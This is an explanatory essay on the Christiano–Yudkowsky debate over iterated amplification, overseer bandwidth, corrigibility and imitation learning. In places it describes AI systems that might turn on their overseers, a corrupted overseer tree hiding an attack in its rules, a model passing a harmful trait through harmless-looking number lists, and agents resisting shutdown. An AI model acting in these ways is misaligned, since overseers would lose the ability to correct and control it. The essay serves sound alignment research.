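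Christiano replied that he didn't need an exact match, only a model that never failed irrecoverably, and that the model could keep a wide margin around such failures. He guessed that a large enough network, trained on enough of the altered photographs, would classify them correctly, and he asked whether Yudkowsky predicted the opposite. Training such a network would clearly test part of the dispute, but it wouldn't settle the rest, because a network that resists small changes to images might still attack its overseers on some rare input.

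Wei Dai, who questioned the scheme persistently, found a gap in the inductive argument that each safe agent would produce a safe successor. The amplified system has to check that its successor is benign, but Christiano assumed only that it performs well *on average*. It might check every possible agent correctly except the one it is about to train. Christiano proposed making checks of the current agent about half of the system's work. A system that always got these checks wrong would then succeed at no more than about half its tasks, so it would not perform well on average. The repair seems sound as long as the checking isn't too hard for the system to learn, and Christiano acknowledged that researchers still had to show this.

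### Copies of copies

Each round of amplification trains a new agent to imitate a system built from earlier imitations, so Yudkowsky wanted to know how quickly good intentions would fade as the copying became less exact. He thought this depended on the kind of error. A copy of Christiano that differed only in having an IQ five points lower would be nearly as trustworthy as the original, but one that merely seemed human to a human judge could have any fault the judge couldn't detect.

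Christiano said his argument didn't depend on the copies closely resembling people. They could be much less capable and "mess up all over the place", as long as they never began to optimize for something harmful. Their lower ability would then reduce what the system could do without making it hostile.

To find out who is right, researchers could train several generations and measure changes in ability and motive separately. The 2018 amplification experiments measured only accuracy, which fell slightly at each level. Researchers later found that a model can pass on a harmful trait through harmless-looking lists of numbers, which suggests that changes in motive would be harder to measure than changes in ability.

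### Understanding in one-day pieces

The best-known of Yudkowsky's challenges resembles Christiano's own textbook case. It involves many copies of a clever person who knows only arithmetic. Each copy works for a single day, which is long enough to learn algebra. Yudkowsky asked how they could ever invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives without computing all of them. He chose this method because no everyday comparison explains it well enough for an engineer to use it.

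The copies could follow instructions that add up to an intelligent program, but then their good intentions wouldn't matter. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols without understanding Chinese. The man can't use the room to order the meal he wants, because he doesn't know what the symbols mean. Similarly, a copy that doesn't understand an optimization method can't tell whether the bureaucracy is using it for good or evil.

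Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming good parts always make a good whole. In his view, a system becomes hostile because some process in it optimizes for the wrong thing, so he wanted to start with agents that contained no such process and combine them without adding one. He agreed that the plan fails if the agents can become more capable only by running a program they don't understand.

Yudkowsky also doubted that more rounds of amplification would keep helping. He gave the example of a network that plays slightly better Go when it runs for longer, but only up to a point. A second network trained to produce the first one's later states directly would reach that point sooner but wouldn't get past it, because its training includes no outside information about which moves win. Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but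 he expected that people would eventually reach good enough answers, even if each had little time.

He proposed to settle the question by experiment, once the two of them had found simple tasks on which they expected different results. This seems right, but the choice of task matters a great deal. In Yudkowsky's view, reasoning that people can write down is only part of intelligence. Someone who can talk through a Go position but never improves by playing lacks another part, and an overseer would have to judge steps such as "develop a feel for Go". Success at tasks that people already do in writing, such as long multiplication, would therefore not answer his objection.

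### Overseers who see much or little

A related difficulty is deciding how much of a problem each person in the system should see. Wei Dai raised it in many comments, and Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, named the two options. A high-bandwidth overseer can read anything that fits into a working period of fifteen minutes to a day. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only inputs from a limited set and passes everything else along unread.

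The set of possible inputs would be very small. Christiano had speculated that 10⁸ inputs would probably be safe and 10³⁰ probably wouldn't. According to Saunders, that range corresponds to arbitrary phrases of two to seven words, or to between 6 and 24 pixels of a coarse grey image.

Suppose the task is to translate a German letter that includes the sentence "Sie hat ihm einen Korb gegeben". This literally means "She gave him a basket", but Germans use it to say that she turned him down. A high-bandwidth overseer who knows German reads the whole letter, recognizes the idiom and can tell whether the writer is joking or bitter. But if the next page contains a threat or a brilliant but false argument, the overseer reads that too, and may pass it on to every other copy.

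Low-bandwidth overseers see two words at a time. One who sees "einen Korb" can only translate it as "a basket". Others can check a list to see whether the phrase belongs to an idiom, so together they may still translate the sentence correctly. No single overseer reads the whole threat, but they also all miss its bitter tone unless someone has managed to write instructions for recognizing bitterness from pairs of words.

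For inputs this small, a lookup table could replace the person. Filling in 10⁸ entries at one minute each would take one person about 190 years of continuous work, but a large team could finish it and also look for harmful entries. However, the system would no longer learn from people how to reason in the ordinary sense. As Saunders put it, people would first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI would learn from that.

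Christiano thought such a system could still do a lot. It could, for example, learn to use the work of human translators safely. He also described a game in which two debaters argue about whether an image shows a cat. One says that it has pointed ears, then that two lines meet at about 60 degrees at the tip of an ear, and keeps narrowing the claim until it concerns a single pixel, which the judge may look at. He had played three rounds and thought the honest side could win quite easily. Wei Dai replied that this works only for differences people can explain, and that most people can tell apart two similar faces without being able to say how.

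The question to test, according to the reply, is whether enough explicit steps can replace skills that people can't describe. If not, the secure version of amplification will be less capable than ordinary machine learning, which picks up such skills from examples. Wei Dai also suggested a compromise, in which a high-bandwidth system writes the rules for a low-bandwidth one. A tree of 10¹⁵ people might be able to write the rules before anything corrupted it, even if a tree of 10²⁰ couldn't. Another reader pointed out that a corrupted tree could hide the attack in the rules.

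### Corrigibility

Christiano's optimism about amplification rested partly on the idea of corrigibility, which he set out in *Corrigibility* on 10 June 2017. He called an agent corrigible if it helps its users find and correct mistakes in it, stay informed about what it does, clarify what they want, and keep control of their resources. Researchers often used the word more narrowly, for an AI that lets people switch it off.

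He argued that act-based agents can have this property without a special mechanism, because an agent with only a rough idea of Hugh can predict that he wants the off button to work and dislikes being lied to. By contrast, an agent that pursues its own version of Hugh's long-term values, and accepts correction only because that serves those values, becomes his opponent if its version differs even slightly from his.

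His second claim was that corrigible agents tend to improve. Suppose Arthur wrongly believes that Hugh likes long emails. If Arthur wants to give Hugh what he prefers, it has reason to discover the error, and to build a successor that follows Hugh's actual preferences instead of Arthur's mistaken idea of them. Christiano compared this to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of a balance beam, because small missteps in a ravine lead back to the path. Amplification might distort an agent's values slightly in each round, but as long as the agent stayed corrigible, it would try to correct the distortion.

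Christiano called the argument "not at all formal" and gave about a 50 percent chance that corrigibility has a clean definition that plays an important role in analysing AI. He also admitted that an agent that *learns* to be corrigible may not stay corrigible on unusual inputs, since any learned behaviour can fail there.

Yudkowsky agreed that corrigibility probably has a simple core but expected training to miss it, because deference conflicts with most ways of thinking. He compared it to a superintelligence that believes 51 is a prime number and is otherwise perfectly sane. Such a mind may be possible, but as it got smarter, almost everything else it knew would push it toward noticing that 51 is 3 × 17. Similarly, an agent that defers to people while it is about as clever as they are might stop once it could examine and rewrite its own reasoning. Christiano answered that corrigibility would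 shape how the agent reasons rather than being a separate belief it could reconsider. Tests on weak systems can't settle the disagreement, since both views predict that a weak system can learn to defer. Researchers would have to train increasingly capable systems and see whether deference becomes easier or harder to maintain.

Wei Dai doubted that an agent built from low-bandwidth overseers would be competent to help someone clarify their preferences, because it would have few of the instincts people use to notice when a request is ambiguous. Dividing the task can also go wrong. Saunders gave the example of splitting "What does the user want me to do?" into "What are the user's values?" and "What action is best according to those values?", which produces an agent that optimizes for its own guess about the user.

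Another commenter compared the agent to a new chief executive who doesn't share the founder's sense of what matters. The executive may be willing to consult the founder but not realize which decisions call for it. Christiano replied that missing an important moral question is a mistake, and an agent can make one without being incorrigible. He meant that a corrigible agent helps as well as it can, not that it reaches some standard of helpfulness. This makes his claim more plausible but less reassuring, because corrigibility doesn't protect against an irreversible mistake.

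In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong (2018) argued that corrigibility in a strong sense requires solving the problem of human values first, especially for powerful AIs whose decisions have long-term effects. Christiano conceded in a comment on it that nobody had defined the concept precisely and that he knew of no training method that would ensure corrigibility.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) makes progress on a narrower version of the problem. It presents a way to modify nearly any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts changes through designated channels, without a loss of performance. The method uses predictions of the reward the agent would get if it could block updates without penalty. This addresses only the incentive to resist correction, which is one item on Christiano's list. The pessimistic view also remains current. *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*,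 on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that an AI with almost any goal will try to avoid being shut down, because shutdown makes the goal less likely to be achieved.

### Whether an imitator can go on learning

Cohen and Hutter (2025) defended the safety of copying people in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, which answers six arguments that an advanced imitator would threaten humanity, including two by Yudkowsky and one by Christiano. Byrnes, who defends approval-direction but rejects amplification, thinks the problem with imitation is its limited power. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes predicted that amplified systems would be unable to cause or prevent the main danger, and so would matter about as much to superintelligence as search engines do.

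Byrnes's *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) argues that a network trained to imitate a person can't learn to keep learning as that person does. When a person studies for months, the connections in their brain change. The network's weights (the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned) stop changing once training ends, so it has to reproduce the effects of months of learning using only those fixed weights and the text in front of it.

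Byrnes illustrated this with a language model trained on data that includes nothing about linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices. Someone then gives it several textbooks on the subject and asks it to go beyond them. Byrnes predicted that it would fail. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, and the model has only a fixed number of layers in which to take these steps each time it produces a word. It can write notes, but it reads them with the same weights, so it doesn't understand them either. A human beginner wouldn't get far either if given the notes she would write six months later.

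One commenter disagreed about the notes, arguing that a model could write an explanation suited to its own way of reading, so that its early layers can quickly decode the new idea and its later layers can build on it. The commenter thought reinforcement learning could teach a model to do this, though perhaps inefficiently. The commenter agreed that the models of the time would fail the linear algebra test, but doubted that automating AI research would require learning on that scale. Nobody had run the test, which would be expensive but would settle much of the dispute.

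The argument applies to amplification less directly than it may seem, because every round includes training, which changes the weights, so the system as a whole keeps learning. Byrnes would say that this learning comes from the program that collects data and retrains the model, not from imitation. But the new data must come from copies whose weights are fixed during the round. If those copies can't form a concept that the last round lacked, their data will contain nothing new for the model to learn. This problem is close to Yudkowsky's question about workers who live for one day, except that the limit is on layers instead of time.

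Another reader replied to Byrnes that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had solved an open problem from FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. The reader thought Yudkowsky's case against bootstrapping might therefore rule out things that models had already done. If systems with fixed weights can't get beyond what they learned in training, it is hard to see how one solved a problem that had defeated mathematicians. Byrnes offered a partial answer, that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models, however impressive their results, had not yet produced useful new conceptual frameworks. On this view, the models combine existing concepts very well but don't invent new ones.

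AI systems have produced much more famous results since that exchange, so the reply is stronger now than when the reader made it. These results are evidence against any low limit on what fixed weights and long written reasoning can do. They are weaker evidence for amplification, because the systems also learn by reinforcement on problems with checkable answers. Those answers give them an outside standard, which Yudkowsky's Go network lacked, but Christiano wanted a method for questions that have no such standard.

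Researchers are also trying to remove the limitation. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observed in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field mostly treats continual learning as managing the text a model can see. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) proposed a method that changes the weights in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, but still called learning new skills without losing old ones a fundamental challenge.

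### Christiano's later assessment

In reply to the question *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?* (2021), Christiano called iterated amplification a plausible way to train superhuman systems, but still a research direction because each specific version was unsatisfactory in some way. He still thought that a tree of questions could be arbitrarily large compared with its overseer, but now believed that the models' abilities limited its size. Work on debate had run into the same limit, because some arguments were too tangled for either side to find the flaw.

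The other limit is that some facts can't be found by dividing a question into smaller ones. In the interview with Filan, Christiano gave the example of the Eiffel Tower's height, which somebody has to measure or read about. A network absorbs many such facts during training, and the finished network can't necessarily repeat the steps by which it learned them. Because amplification breaks a task into pieces that the trained AI can do, it may never recover those facts.

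He therefore moved to a method called imitative generalization, which searches for a reference manual to give to people:

best manual = the one that most improves people's predictions of the training data when they trust what it says

For example, if people have to predict the next word on millions of web pages, a manual that gives the tower's height will help them on some of those pages. The search for a good manual takes the place of training a network, but it produces something people can use. Christiano considered this a continuation of amplification, since people could still divide up questions while consulting the manual.

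He didn't think it was enough, and told Filan that a manual written in words would be hopeless for much of what a network knows. A network might contain a simulation described by a billion numbers, and searching for a book containing those numbers would be much harder than training the network. Even a person who had the book might learn the position of every atom and still not know where the people were.
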